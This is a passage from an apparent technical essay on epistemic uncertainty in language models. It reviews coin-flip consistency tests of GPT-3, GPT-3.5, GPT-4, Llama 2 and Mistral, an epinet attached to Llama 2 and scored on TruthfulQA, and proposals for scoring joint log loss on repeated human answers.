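The other models were Llama 2, Mistral and two sizes of GPT-3. On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suspect that training the newer two to follow instructions caused the decline. Even a small chance of going wrong at each outcome adds up over a long run. If that chance is 1 per cent, a run of 25 outcomes has a 22 per cent chance of going wrong, and a run of 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

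This makes it hard to choose a run length for the missing-data method. Short runs give noisy results, since the share of heads in 25 fair flips has a standard deviation of 0.1. Longer runs reduce the noise but give the model more opportunity to drift.

*Active Exploration* explicitly allows a model that violates the property, as long as its log loss is low. But a large drift rules out a low loss, so it matters even if we care only about good predictions and not about being Bayesian. By Pinsker's inequality, if the predictions for the next outcome and for a later one differ by d, the joint KL is at least d²/2. A drift of 0.1 therefore implies an error of at least 0.005 nats. That error is small, but under the earlier bound on lost reward it still allows a loss of 0.1.

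Passing the test is weak evidence that the joint predictions are good. A model that treats every flip as independent never drifts, and neither does one that copies earlier answers in the right proportions. Suppose that after n answers a model copies a randomly chosen earlier answer with probability n/(n + 2), and otherwise guesses heads or tails evenly. Its predictions match Bayesian inference with a uniform prior exactly. They are right for a coin of unknown bias and wrong for one known to be fair. Distinguishing these cases requires real repeated answers, because the model passes any test of internal consistency in both.

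Falck and colleagues also measured whether uncertainty shrinks at the proper rate as a model sees more flips. They had each model generate half as many flips as it had observed, and recorded how much the estimated bias varied between runs. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference. This measure is blunter than it looks. For a fair coin and a long history, two thirds of the variance in a correct Bayesian model comes from chance in the generated flips, and only a third from uncertainty about the bias. A model with no epistemic uncertainty at all would have a spread only 18 per cent smaller, and it would shrink at the same rate. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

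The tests used general-purpose models without fine-tuning, so they are mainly evidence against the prompting route. Falck and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a remedy. Pair prediction is also less vulnerable to the problems they found, because it involves predicting only one answer ahead.

### An epinet on Llama 2

In *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) instead attached an epinet to Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to try to reduce false statements. They kept Llama 2 frozen and combined the epinet with DoLa, an existing method that favours words whose predicted probability rises between an earlier layer and a late one. They fed the epinet the hidden values of both layers and added its output to DoLa's before the softmax.

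They tested it on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. MC1 and MC2 are two versions of the task, with one correct option or several:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 1 pass through the training data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
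| With DoLa and epinet, 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

After one pass, the epinet had changed almost nothing. The gain on MC1 was about one question. After more training, the final version scored below plain Llama 2 on both tasks.

Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, which is very plausible. Their software had to hold all the training data in memory, so they could train their epinet, which had some 22 million weights, on only about 67,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 600 passages. They also considered training finished when the loss stabilised below 0.1 nats per token. Nobody can predict new text that well, so a loss that low would mean the epinet had largely memorised the passages.

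More data might have prevented the harm, but there was little reason to expect a benefit. On ImageNet, an epinet hardly changed the averaged predictions, and its advantage lay in how the individual predictions varied with z. Verma and colleagues did not use that variation to decide when the model should decline to answer, and they did not measure joint log loss. TruthfulQA is also an awkward choice, because it tests misconceptions that are common in the text language models learn from. A model that has read the same false claim many times may have no epistemic uncertainty about it. The experiment shows that a small epinet trained on very little text doesn't make Llama 2 more truthful, but it doesn't test whether an epinet can identify the questions that a language model hasn't learned to answer.

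### Joint scores on real questions

Many question-answering benchmarks could not settle that either. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models (2024)* points out that when a question has one known answer, a model's uncertainty is effectively always epistemic, so there is no other kind to distinguish it from. The paper uses ordinary text, where some words are predictable in principle and others are the writer's choice. To get labels without asking people, it runs a large language model over the text and finds places where that model's entropy is near zero. If another model is uncertain there, it is probably missing something it could have learned. However, the large model's mistakes carry over into the labels, and where the large model is also uncertain, its entropy doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

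A more direct test would score a language model's joint log loss on several people's independent answers to the same question. None of the experiments in this section did that with a large model. The language models that Johnson and colleagues trained on pairs were tiny and learned from artificial data. Falck and colleagues tested larger models, none newer than GPT-4, but only for consistency. The test would need both ambiguous questions and questions with a single answer that the model may not have learned. A model that always copies the first answer would then score poorly on the ambiguous questions, and one that ignores the first answer would score poorly on the others.
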